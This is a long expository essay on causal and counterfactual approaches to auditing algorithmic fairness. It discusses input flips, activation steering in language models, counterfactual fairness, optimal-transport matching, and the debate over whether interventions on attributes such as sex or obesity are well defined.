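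Garg and colleagues made an exception for edits that should change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good detector should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them could harm the more vulnerable group. They had no reliable way to identify these pairs, so they concentrated on comments that human raters had marked as harmless, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs.

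Training a model with a penalty for any difference between its scores for the two versions of a comment cut the average gap to 0.002. But the new model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. A model can also pass the test by giving both versions the same wrong score. Another model, which replaced every identity word with the same placeholder, did this when it scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61.

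Garg and colleagues argue that they avoid the dispute over whether anyone can intervene on a person's race, because they make well-defined interventions on the words of a text. That is right for their task, where the model judges the comment itself and the identity word is part of the comment. A name on a résumé is different, because the employer is judging the person named.

### When the model has no field for the attribute

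Suppose the lender deletes the field a, so that the score is 10x. Flipping a now has no effect on any score, as was the case for the hiring program that read only the certificate. But applicants with a = 0 score 30, 40 or 50, and those with a = 1 score 50, 60 or 70. The lender still approves exactly the same people as before, none of the first group and two-thirds of the second, so the whole gap in approvals came through the record x.

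Leaving out the attribute is called fairness through unawareness. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, consider it unsuitable where other, easily available information reveals the attribute and where there is good evidence that the protected group faces structural barriers. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) simulates 5,000 loan applicants and a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance exceeds $225,000. Gender is not in the rule, but it affects both salary and balance, and the bank approves 40 percent of the men and 13.5 percent of the women.

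Galhotra and colleagues report that in 2016, Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not use race but excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was eligible. A flip test would have had no race field to change. Themis would also have missed the exclusion if run on random inputs, which have no link between race and place. Galhotra and colleagues proved that on the full set of possible inputs, a gap between groups cannot exceed the causal discrimination score. The proof does not apply to a real population, where the other fields differ between groups. They recommend also measuring discrimination on inputs that represent the people who will use the system.

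A developer can train a model to pass a flip test by adding a copy of every training example with the attribute flipped and the correct answer unchanged. This is a common remedy for bias, but *Prediction Sensitivity* warns that the model may still learn to discriminate through features correlated with the attribute, since the flipped copies don't change those features.

The flip can't settle whether the remaining gap is unfair, which is a moral question. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) was early to distinguish an attribute from its proxies. It also lets people declare some variables "resolving", meaning that a decision can fairly depend on them even though the attribute influences them. For example, an employer might require certain language skills, although country of origin affects who has them. The standard case is admissions to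 the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone who regards choice of department as a fair reason will see no discrimination by the admissions committee. But the paper adds that hostile departments might have influenced where women applied. Similarly, finding that the flip has no effect clears the lender only if the record x is a fair basis for lending.

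### Inputs that describe nobody

Kilbertus asks readers to imagine an employer who rejects a pregnant woman's application, and then the same case if she had been a man. This could mean that she was born male, that the recruiters merely took her for a man, or that she is now a pregnant man. If the application mentions the pregnancy, an input flip produces the third case, because it changes the sex and leaves everything else in place.

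Flipping an applicant's sex while leaving the rest of the application unchanged can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. A model that rejects every application that mentions a pregnancy will still reject a pregnant woman's application after the auditor changes her sex to male. The flip will show no effect of sex, although almost everyone the model rejects for this reason is a woman.

A flip can also produce a false alarm. *FairLay-ML* (2024) gives an example from census data, a Black male cleaner who works 80 hours a week and whose family relationship is listed as "Husband". The model predicts an income of more than $50,000. Changing only his sex to female brings the prediction below $50,000, which looks like discrimination. But the edited record describes a female husband, and changing "Husband" to "Wife" as well brings the prediction back above $50,000.

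Other combinations are possible but rare. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that segregation links race to postcode in the United States, so changing an applicant's race but not their postcode may produce a profile that seldom or never appears in the data.

Training barely constrains a model's output on inputs that match no real case, so that output is weak evidence of how the model treats real people. Suppose one loan model scores applicants as 10x + 5a, where x is the applicant's record and a is the flipped attribute. A second model gives the same scores, except that it gives zero to any file with a = 1 and a record below 5. No such applicant exists, so the two models score every real applicant identically, and real data can't reveal the difference. For an applicant with a record of 3, flipping a from 0 to 1 raises the first model's score from 30 to 35 but lowers the second's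 from 30 to zero. Both results accurately describe the models, but no real applicant will ever receive the second model's penalty.

Still, auditors have a good reason to use unusual inputs, because ordinary data may not show which of two closely related inputs a model uses, as with the predictors based on age and income. Galhotra and colleagues also warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. *FlipTest* (2019), by contrast, runs the model only on inputs that resemble its data, where its outputs are more likely to be reliable. An unrealistic flip can show that a model uses a field, but the auditor needs realistic inputs to find out how many people this affects and by how much.

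### Flips inside the network

If the wording of the input causes the problem, an auditor with access to the model's internals might change the attribute there instead. Cyberey and colleagues did this with activation steering. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction, called the steering vector, in the space of these numbers.

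To find a gender vector, they ran each model on sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. They weighted each sentence's activations by how much more probability the model then gave to one gender than to the other. For race, they used pairs of sentences in African American and mainstream White English. In the test inputs, they removed explicit statements of the attribute or made them neutral. They then changed the activations h at one layer to

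h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the steering vector and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the input's existing signal of the concept, and adding λv puts a chosen amount back. They varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, ran the remaining layers each time, and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

They compared this with ordinary input flips on four invented tasks, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For college admissions and medical questions, both methods showed little bias in most models. The results for credit scoring varied more. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, on the predicted chance of being a bad credit risk. A negative number means the effect favours women.

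| Model | Flipping the gender field | Using strongly male or female names | Steering with the stereotype vector | Steering with a vector from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

The results with names are the best evidence that steering can reveal a real effect. Flipping the gender field suggested that Llama-3.1-8B hardly used gender, but steering suggested that it did, and so did names that American parents give almost only to boys or only to girls. For Qwen2.5-7B, steering revealed nothing that the ordinary flip had missed. The effect sizes are only loosely comparable, because a slope measures the change per unit of λ and the full range is two units.

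Cyberey and colleagues also checked for side effects by calculating how much of the variation in each model's credit predictions came from other fields, such as credit history and savings. Steering changed the shares of the five most important fields by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for flipping the gender field and 0.07 for adding names. By this measure steering has smaller side effects, but the check covers only the fields in the loan file, and the steering direction might also represent other things.

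The results for race are harder to interpret. In a mock trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, steering Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, towards the Black end of the race direction raised its conviction rate by 19.66 points per unit. Steering with a race vector from a different set of texts raised it by 4.62 points per unit. Stating in the prompt that the defendant was Black instead of White lowered the rate by 14.70 points. Steering and prompting thus had opposite effects, and one steering effect was about four times the other.

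Changing an internal direction is therefore best understood as a different edit from an input flip. It is well defined in the same sense, because the auditor can run the model with and without the change. But its effects depend on the texts used to produce the vector. The gender vector comes from sentences full of stereotyped traits and occupations, so it probably shifts some of those along with gender. Cyberey and colleagues included such associations on purpose to capture more than explicit labels. They also found many sentences that the models associated with a different racial group from the one on the label. Steering can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. This is the same problem as with the pregnant applicant, but it is harder to notice inside the network.

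Steering has a clear advantage when the input has no gender field to flip. A language model may still infer an applicant's sex from hobbies or phrasing and use that inference in its decision, and steering can detect this. But it can't detect a disparity that arises without such an inference. The loan model that scores applicants at 10x has no internal representation of a to steer, yet it approves two-thirds of one group and none of the other.

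## Tests that carry the change through to the rest of a person's record

An input flip leaves the rest of the file as it was, so it misses any gap that arises because the attribute has already affected the person's record. Other tests change the attribute and then work out what the whole record would have been. The standard one is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined as follows. For every attribute value a, alternative value a′ and record x,

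P(Ŷₐ = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | A = a, X = x)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, y is any value it can take, and the subscript is the attribute value in the actual or imagined world. Both sides concern the same person, about whom the auditor knows a and x. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* describes the condition as requiring that, given what we know about this person, the prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different.

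Calculating the right-hand side takes abduction, action and prediction. This test compares f(x, a) with f(x′, a′), where x′ is the record the same person would have had under a′, whereas a flip leaves x unchanged and compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′). If the first equation in the loan example, x = 4 + 2a + u, is right, the rejected applicant would have had a record of 7 and a score of 75 instead of 50, so the lender's model is not counterfactually fair.

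### Building a predictor that passes

Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor passes the test if it uses only inputs that the attribute does not affect. They describe three ways to find such inputs, each with stronger assumptions than the last. At Level 1, the inputs are observed features, but in many problems the attribute affects all or nearly all of them. At Level 2, the developer assumes that hidden background factors partly determine the features. At Level 3, the developer assumes an exact equation for each feature, usually a formula plus an error term, and predicts from the error terms.

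Their algorithm starts from a causal model that the developer supplies. For each person in the training data, it draws several plausible values of the background factors, given that person's attribute and record. It then trains a predictor on these values, along with any features that the attribute does not affect. For a new person, it repeats the draws and averages the predictions. It uses the features that the attribute does affect only to infer the background factors.

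"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a model that uses only the car's colour will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race removes the overcharge, because the race term exactly cancels the influence of race on colour and leaves only aggressiveness. The fair predictor therefore needs race as an input.

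An input flip would misrepresent this predictor. Changing the driver's race while keeping the car red changes the predicted accident rate, even though the prediction would have been the same if she had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues explain that two people with the same record but different attributes must differ in their background factors, so comparing them does not show what would have happened to either one if their attribute had been different.

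### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on real data from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, undergraduate grades, law-school entrance exam score and average grade in the first year of law school. The researchers wanted to predict the first-year grade. They believed that race and sex affect all three measures of performance, so no inputs were left for Level 1.

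At Level 2 they assumed that a hidden factor called knowledge, independent of race and sex, affects all three measures, and they inferred its likely value for each student. At Level 3 they used race and sex to predict the undergraduate grades and the exam score, and kept only the amount by which each student did better or worse than predicted. They trained on 80 percent of the students and measured the error on the rest.

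| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Grades and exam score, minus what race and sex predict | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5 to 6 percent larger than the full model's. To test the full and unaware models for fairness, the researchers assumed the Level 2 model was true and used it to generate scores for the students, first with their actual race and sex and then with different ones. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, but shifted the unaware model's less. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex had little effect on grades or exam scores in the fitted causal model.

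The experiment shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness, but it is not evidence that the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors are fair. They are fair by construction if their causal models are right. Kusner and colleagues expected this criticism and replied that researchers normally evaluate causal methods by assuming a true model, and that checking the model is a separate task.

### What happens when the equation is wrong

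The lender can try the Level 3 method. If x = 4 + 2a + u, then u = x − 4 − 2a. The lender uses u as its new score and approves anyone who scores 1. The table shows what each person would score under each of the two equations that fit every possible experiment.

| Background factor u | With a = 0 | With a = 1, if x = 6 + u | With a = 1, if x = 6 − u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Record 3, result −1 | Record 5, result −1 | Record 7, result 1 |
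| 0 | Record 4, result 0 | Record 6, result 0 | Record 6, result 0 |
| 1 | Record 5, result 1 | Record 7, result 1 | Record 5, result −1 |

Under the first equation, everyone gets the same result with either attribute value, so the new rule is counterfactually fair. Under the second, the applicant with a record of 5 gets 1 but would have got −1 with a = 1, so the lender approves this applicant only because a = 0. People with u = −1, by contrast, would get the loan only with a = 1.

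The lender cannot determine from any data which column is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable usually cannot prove such an equation wrong. They recommend treating a causal model as a provisional conjecture and, when several models are plausible, making the predictor approximately fair under all of them. Exact fairness under both loan equations would leave the lender little basis for distinguishing applicants. The first equation requires equal treatment for records of 5 with a = 0 and 7 with a = 1, and the second requires it for records of 3 with a = 0 and 7 with a = 1. The lender would therefore have to treat the strongest and weakest applicants in each group alike, and could separate them only from those in the middle.

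Counterfactual parity has the advantage that an experiment can check it, because it compares only averages. Kusner and colleagues reject criteria of this kind because the averages could be equal even with strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half. For example, the lender's new rule approves one person in three at either setting of a under both equations, but under the second, changing a from 0 to 1 takes the loan from a third of people and gives it to another third.

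*Causal Interventions for Fairness* proposes a compromise for choosing public policies, such as which schools should get money for advanced classes. It limits how much anyone can be expected to gain from a policy because of their group, and compares people using only features that the attribute does not affect. Researchers could in principle estimate this limit by experiment. But the test ignores much of what makes a person's case individual. In the loan file, the attribute affects every feature, so the test would again compare only averages.

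### Is it just equal group rates?

The lender's new rule gives results of −1, 0 and 1 in equal proportions to both groups. It therefore satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Checking this doesn't require a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are essentially equivalent.

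One half of their argument is sound in simple cases. If the background factors are independent of the attribute, and everyone would get the same prediction with either attribute value, then averaging over people gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for university admissions when nothing affects both sex and the other variables. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the result does not hold for every version of counterfactual fairness. For example, if one group is older but the attribute did not cause the difference, a counterfactually fair predictor may use age and so give the groups different results.

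The other half of Rosenblatt and Witter's claim is that a trivial change can make any predictor with equal group rates counterfactually fair. They define the person's background factor as the predictor's output, then predict that factor. Since this factor does not vary with the attribute, the prediction doesn't either.

Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, objects that giving a calculated number this name does not make it a cause of anything. In his counterexample, a person's record would be X₀ with one attribute value and X₁ with the other. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation across people is ρ. A predictor that measures how many standard deviations each person is above or below their own group's average has equal group rates. But whether it treats an individual the same in both worlds depends on ρ, and nobody observes both records for one person. The two loan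 equations are the extreme cases, ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. If ρ = 1, someone one standard deviation above their group's average would also have been one above in the other group. If ρ = −1, they would have been one below.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove that for any predictor with equal group rates, some causal model makes it fair, and they say openly that they choose the model to suit the predictor. Silva points out that someone else can choose a model that fits the data equally well and makes the same predictor unfair. Silva's argument is stronger here because an auditor wants to know about the actual world. Unequal rates can still show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair in the simple case, even without the exact equation, but equal rates cannot show that it is.

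Rosenblatt and Witter's other criticism still holds after Silva's reply. They repeated the law-school experiment and compared how the methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The order changed drastically between the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors, although both aim at the same kind of fairness. The Level 3 predictions also differed between groups, because the residuals of the grades and exam scores were not fully independent of race and sex. Rescaling predictions within each group removed that difference, with an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3.

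Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair method should keep the original order of people within each group. They prove, with an invented example about height and charm, that this requirement can conflict with counterfactual fairness. The lender would face the same conflict if the second equation were true, because a person's record would then rise with u when a = 0 and fall with u when a = 1. A counterfactually fair rule that favours better records in one group would therefore have to favour worse records in the other.

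### Allowing some routes from attribute to decision

Basic counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the attribute, including effects that many people find acceptable. By this standard, the Berkeley admissions would be unfair even if the committees ignored sex, because women applied to more competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe a path-specific version. The auditor lists which routes from the attribute to the decision count as unfair, then recalculates the variables on those routes as if the attribute had been different. All other variables keep their actual values.

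Suppose the first loan equation is right, and the 2 points that a = 1 adds to a record have two sources. One point comes from employers who pay people with a = 1 more, and the other from a savings course that these people more often choose to take. The rejected applicant has a record of 5 and a score of 50. With the lender's original model, the answer depends on which routes the auditor lets the change travel along:

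| Routes that count as unfair | Imagined record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lender's use of the field a | 5 | 55 | Rejection |
| The field and employers' pay | 6 | 65 | Approval |
| The field, pay and the course | 7 | 75 | Approval |

The first row is the input flip, which is the path-specific test for someone who objects only to the direct route. The last row is ordinary counterfactual fairness. Choosing a row is a moral judgement. Calculating any row but the first requires equations for the routes the auditor considers unfair, although Kusner and colleagues say that in some causal graphs, weaker assumptions about which counterfactuals are independent of one another are enough. The test is still counterfactual, because the attribute takes different values on different routes for the same person.

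Data alone cannot show which causal paths carry an attribute's influence to a prediction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* proves this with two hypothetical worlds in which the attribute, features, outcomes and best possible predictions have exactly the same joint distribution. In one world, the attribute affects the prediction only through a variable that people have declared acceptable, while in the other, some of its influence bypasses that variable. Any fairness measure calculated from the data alone would have the same value in both worlds.

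### Intervening on a proxy

The same paper tries to avoid imagining a change in someone's race or sex. It instead considers interventions on a proxy P, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home. A predictor R has no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for any two values p and p′. This is an interventional question about a population, so it doesn't require anyone to know how a particular person's life would have gone.

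The change still has to carry through to whatever the proxy affects. Suppose the proxy P is 1 for people who live in a certain postcode, and living there takes 2 points off a person's financial record X because the local banks have closed. The lender should use X + 2P, which gives the 2 points back. Leaving the postcode out of the loan model will not help, since the record already contains its effect. More generally, if the proxy adds βP to the record, the paper derives a predictor proportional to X − βP. This criterion allows the protected attribute to affect the record in other ways.

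The lender needs a correct causal graph and the form of the equation to find β. Comparing the average records of people inside and outside the postcode is not enough, because the protected attribute may affect both where people live and how good their records are. An experiment that helped randomly chosen people to move could estimate β, but no experiment could show whether 6 + u or 6 − u is correct.

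Unlike a flip, this criterion accounts for how an attribute affects the rest of a person's record. For example, if earlier employers rejected an applicant because of her name, a true intervention on the name would also change her work history. An auditor who edits only the name at the top of her résumé leaves that history as it is.

### Counterparts found by matching

*FlipTest* tests how a model would treat a woman if she were a man, without using a causal model and even when the model has no gender field to change. It uses optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups so that every member of the second group has a partner and the total difference between partners is as small as possible. For large datasets, it trains a neural network to approximate the pairing. The auditor then collects everyone whose prediction differs from their partner's, a set the paper calls the flipset.

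The method can find problems that don't show up in group averages. One test used simulated applicants and a hiring model that another algorithm had trained to equalize hiring rates between men and women. The model hired 27 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Among 10,000 women, 715 were rejected although their male partners were hired, and 1,215 were hired although their partners were rejected. The model had reached nearly equal rates by favoring long hair, and those 715 women tended to have short hair and more work experience than the average woman.

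Another test on the law-school data compared optimal transport with counterfactual fairness, using a model that predicts whether a student will finish in the top half of the class. Under the causal model of Kusner and colleagues, 811 Black applicants would get a better prediction if they were White, compared with 835 under optimal transport. No one's prediction would get worse under either method.

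This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods may share the same assumption. In the loan example, *FlipTest* would pair records of 3, 4 and 5 with records of 5, 6 and 7 in that order, as the equation 6 + u does, because it minimizes total squared distance, which penalizes one large gap more than several small ones. The squared gaps in this pairing add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Pairing 3 with 7, 4 with 6 and 5 with 5, as 6 − u does, gives 16 + 4 + 0 = 20. With ordinary distance, both pairings total 6, so neither would be preferred. The choice of distance has replaced the equation, but it provides no evidence of what would have happened to the applicant.

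The paper uses its pairs to study association, meaning how the model treats similarly placed members of two groups, and does not present them as proof of causation. The pairing can also change traits that the attribute did not affect. In Chicago arrest data, it matched some older Black people with younger White people, only because the White people whom the data labelled high-risk were mostly young. An auditor can use a flipset to decide where to look, but needs other evidence to show who suffered discrimination.

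### Keeping the attribute fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) imagine a different decision instead of changing the applicant's race or sex, then work backwards to the starting conditions that would explain that decision. This is a backtracking counterfactual. The method changes no equations, so it does not need modularity, the assumption that one causal relation can change while the others stay the same.

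Bynum and colleagues' simplest example is an employer who hires anyone who is either qualified or in the majority group. A member of the minority can get the job only by being qualified, while a member of the majority gets it regardless. They turn this idea into two measures. Opportunity is the range of circumstances in which a person or group would get a certain decision, and effort is how far those circumstances are from the actual ones.

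In the original loan model, an applicant with a = 0 would not get a loan at any value of u, while an applicant with a = 1 would get one at two of the three values. This is true under both equations, and the auditor can check it without imagining the same applicant with a different attribute.

The second loan rule, which approves people whose result is 1, is harder to judge. To be approved, people with a = 0 need u = 1 under either equation, while people with a = 1 need u = 1 under the first equation and u = −1 under the second. So although backtracking doesn't require the auditor to imagine a changed attribute, the verdict can still depend on an equation that nobody can check. The auditor must also decide which circumstances people could change, how likely each alternative is, and which of them count as opportunity.

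The last of these choices can decide the result. In one simulation by Bynum and colleagues, an applicant's age group affected one of two qualifications. When both qualifications counted as part of an applicant's opportunity, every predictor failed the test, even one that made random predictions. The same happened with the law-school data when the entrance-exam score counted as opportunity. Because random predictions can fail such a test, failing it cannot show that a particular predictor discriminates. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing whatever made the qualifications unequal, which may be right as a view about society.

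### Generating fair profiles with a language model

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, October 2026) applied these ideas to language models that generate fictional people. An analyst testing software for an employment service might ask for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, job and salary. The model then has to generate several facts, some of which affect others. The analyst may want to remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep any salary difference that comes from education.

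The researchers' system makes these choices outside the language model. It identifies which facts the analyst has supplied and which are missing, fits a statistical model to survey data about real people, and obtains a causal graph from a library or from another language model. The analyst then selects the effects to remove. These can be direct effects, indirect effects through other generated facts, or "spurious" associations, such as a salary gap that exists because the women in the data are older. The system adjusts the statistical model, draws a set of facts from it, and prompts the language model to write a story containing them.

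The researchers tested four open-weight models with 4 to 31 billion parameters, using three American surveys and one synthetic population. Another language-model program extracted the facts from the stories. Before any removal, the system reproduced the reference data's gaps between groups for the last fact in each story to within 0.7 percentage points on average. On their own, the same models were off by 4 to 10 points. Putting the correct probabilities in the prompt was not a reliable substitute, and with Llama 3-8B it increased the error from 4.1 to 12.4 points.

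Removing all three kinds of effect cut the average gap from 6.6 to 0.5 points for the last fact, and from 8.7 to 0.6 points for an earlier fact such as income. In the synthetic population, women's and men's chances of earning less than $50,000 differed by 9.3 points. When the analyst allowed effects that pass through education, 4.2 points of that gap remained.

These results show that language models can follow instructions about a character's salary or schooling. They are not evidence that the models became less biased, because the facts come from the statistical model. The system also depends on representative survey data and a correct causal graph, and the researchers warn that experts may need to correct graphs proposed by a language model.

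Invented people, however, avoid the main difficulty with counterfactual fairness, because a fictional applicant has no actual record that the system must match to an imagined one. Okanović and colleagues prove that when the analyst removes all effects of sex, the generated facts follow the reference group's distribution at the same age. Under their causal assumptions, survey data are enough to estimate that distribution. In the loan example, with a = 0 as the reference, the system would give everyone a record of 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, whichever equation is true.

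The same difficulty arises if the analyst gives a real woman's education in the prompt and asks only for a salary. Her education may already reflect the effect of her sex, so the researchers suggest replacing it with the education she would have had as a man. Their system estimates this by assuming that she would have kept the same rank among people like her, the same assumption that distinguishes 6 + u from 6 − u.

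## When one attribute can be changed in many ways

The loan model stores the attribute in a single field that can hold only 0 or 1, so every auditor who changes it from 0 to 1 makes the same edit. A reference letter has no such field, so an auditor could turn the man in the letter into a woman by replacing the word "male" with "female", changing the pronouns, swapping the first name or rewriting the whole biography. If these edits change the output by different amounts, "the effect of sex" has no single value unless the auditor specifies the edit.

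A causal question is ill-defined when there are several ways to set a variable to the same value and the outcome depends on which one is used. These are called versions of the intervention. Much of the theory about them comes from medicine, where researchers have long argued about whether obesity has a definite effect on lifespan.

### No causation without manipulation

The slogan "no causation without manipulation" comes from a 1986 article by the statistician Paul Holland. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, says Holland distinguished treatments, such as drugs and diets, from attributes, such as obesity and race. An experimenter can define and apply a treatment separately from the person who receives it. An attribute is part of what the person is, and nobody can change it without changing other characteristics. Holland concluded that only treatments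 can be causes. On this view, race can't cause a rejection, but the name on an application can, because an experimenter can assign it.

The slogan does not require the manipulation to be possible today. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, notes that scientists considered the effects of genetic variants well enough defined before anyone could modify genes. Dong thinks Holland's rule still excludes too much, because scientists routinely treat mass and chemical composition as causes, and the effects of these attributes are clear.

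Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected to studies of obesity and mortality that do not specify how people's weight would change. Jones (2024) summarizes their thought experiment in *Paper 1*, in which three randomized trials test exercise, a diet, and both together. In every trial the treated group has lower weight and lower mortality than the control group, but mortality differs from trial to trial. An observational study reports one number for the effect of obesity. To justify that number, the researchers could assume that all ways of changing weight affect mortality equally, which is unlikely. They could instead have in mind a complicated intervention that gives obese people the same mixture of habits and other causes that keeps the rest of the population at its weight, which is probably not feasible.

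The textbook makes the same point with an imaginary patient, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe, the experimenters cause this by cutting his daily exercise, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another, they make him eat more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. The question of what would have happened to Zeus if he had gained 20 kilograms therefore has two answers.

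A description of an intervention can never be completely precise, and it does not have to be. An exercise study need not specify whether people should run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though they could be wrong. *Causal Inference* accepts that experts decide when a question is precise enough and that their judgement changes as they learn more.

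Randomization does not remove the difficulty. The textbook describes two hypothetical trials of an operation, with identical populations and protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, the organizers assign surgeons without regard to risk, and many more patients die. The protocol did not specify how to match patients with surgeons. An audit protocol is just as incomplete if it requires the auditor to change the applicant's sex but does not specify how to change it.

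Some epidemiologists thought this approach was too restrictive. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that obesity, high blood pressure and male sex would no longer count as causes, and that epidemiologists would study only interventions. In the same exchange, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complain in *Authors' Reply to* that nobody has made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

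### When the variable itself is a mixture

Total cholesterol is a harder case than body weight, because it is the sum of parts that do opposite things. The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through an invented example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
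|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. The risk in the whole population in the example is 0.48, so the same instruction could help people or harm them. This is hard to see in observational data, where people who happen to have medium cholesterol have a risk of 0.61. That figure reflects the 73 percent of them who have the dangerous combination, and it would change in a population with a different mixture.

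Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the question of what medium cholesterol does to the heart. A researcher can report both values, put probabilities on the underlying combinations, say "can't tell", or report one value without mentioning the other, which is misleading. They point out that a randomized trial would produce this misleading answer, because its results would not show that they depended on the drug or diet the researchers used.

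In a variation on the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a heart-disease risk of 0.3. The effect on heart disease is then determinate, even though the intervention is still ambiguous. But HDL also causes another disease, whose risk is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of medium cholesterol on that disease depends on how it is reached. Similarly, two edits to a résumé might have the same effect on a model's interview decision but different effects on the salary it recommends.

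### Pearl's defence of do(x)

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) rejects the claim that obesity has no well-defined effect. In his notation, P(death | do(obesity = x)) refers to a minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else as it is, especially the processes that respond to obesity. The expression does not depend on diet or exercise because neither appears in it. Zeus has the same weight in both universes, so on this view the difference between his fates is a side effect of the diet and exercise the experimenters used to change his weight. Researchers who care about the method can instead ask about do(diet = z), which is a legitimate but different question.

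Hernán and Taubman had argued that the obesity studies violate consistency. This is the condition that a person's actual outcome is the one they would have had if someone had set their weight to its actual value. Many statisticians treat consistency as an assumption that can fail. In Pearl's logic it is a theorem, because replacing an equation with the value it already produces cannot change the solution of the other equations. For example, the rejected loan applicant has a = 0 and u = 1, so setting a to 0 gives a record of 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, which the applicant already has. Pearl says that consistency seems to fail only when people confuse a state with the action that brought it about.

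Pearl compares obesity to pressure. By the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, nobody can change the pressure of a gas without also changing its volume, temperature or amount. Drivers can still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride. Doctors, too, can change blood pressure only by first changing other things it depends on. Pearl argues that if this made the effects of blood pressure undefined, doctors would have no reason to measure it.

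In *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl applies the argument to sex. Most people accept the sentence "Mary would not have gotten pregnant had she been a man", whatever else would have been different about her. They are less comfortable with the claim that she would have earned more as a man, because her education and self-esteem might also have been different, and these affect pay. Pearl replies that a complete causal model specifies the education and self-esteem she would have had, and therefore her salary. He accepts that people can reasonably ask how anyone knows the model is right, but regards that as a problem with building the model, not with the meaning of the sentence.

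Pearl (2019) explains in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that the effects of things nobody can change directly also have practical uses. Suppose a diet lowers cholesterol by 2 units, and each unit removed adds 3 months of life. If the diet works only through cholesterol, it adds 2 × 3 = 6 months. If a trial found that the diet added 10 months, the other 4 would have to come from side effects. If cholesterol had no effect on lifespan, no diet that worked only through cholesterol could lengthen life, including diets not yet invented. A causal model that gives the effect of cholesterol may also predict the result of randomly assigning the diet, in which case a trial can refute the model. Pearl compares such indirect tests to the discovery of Neptune through its influence on the orbit of Uranus.

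I find this convincing for pressure, but it does not deal with total cholesterol.

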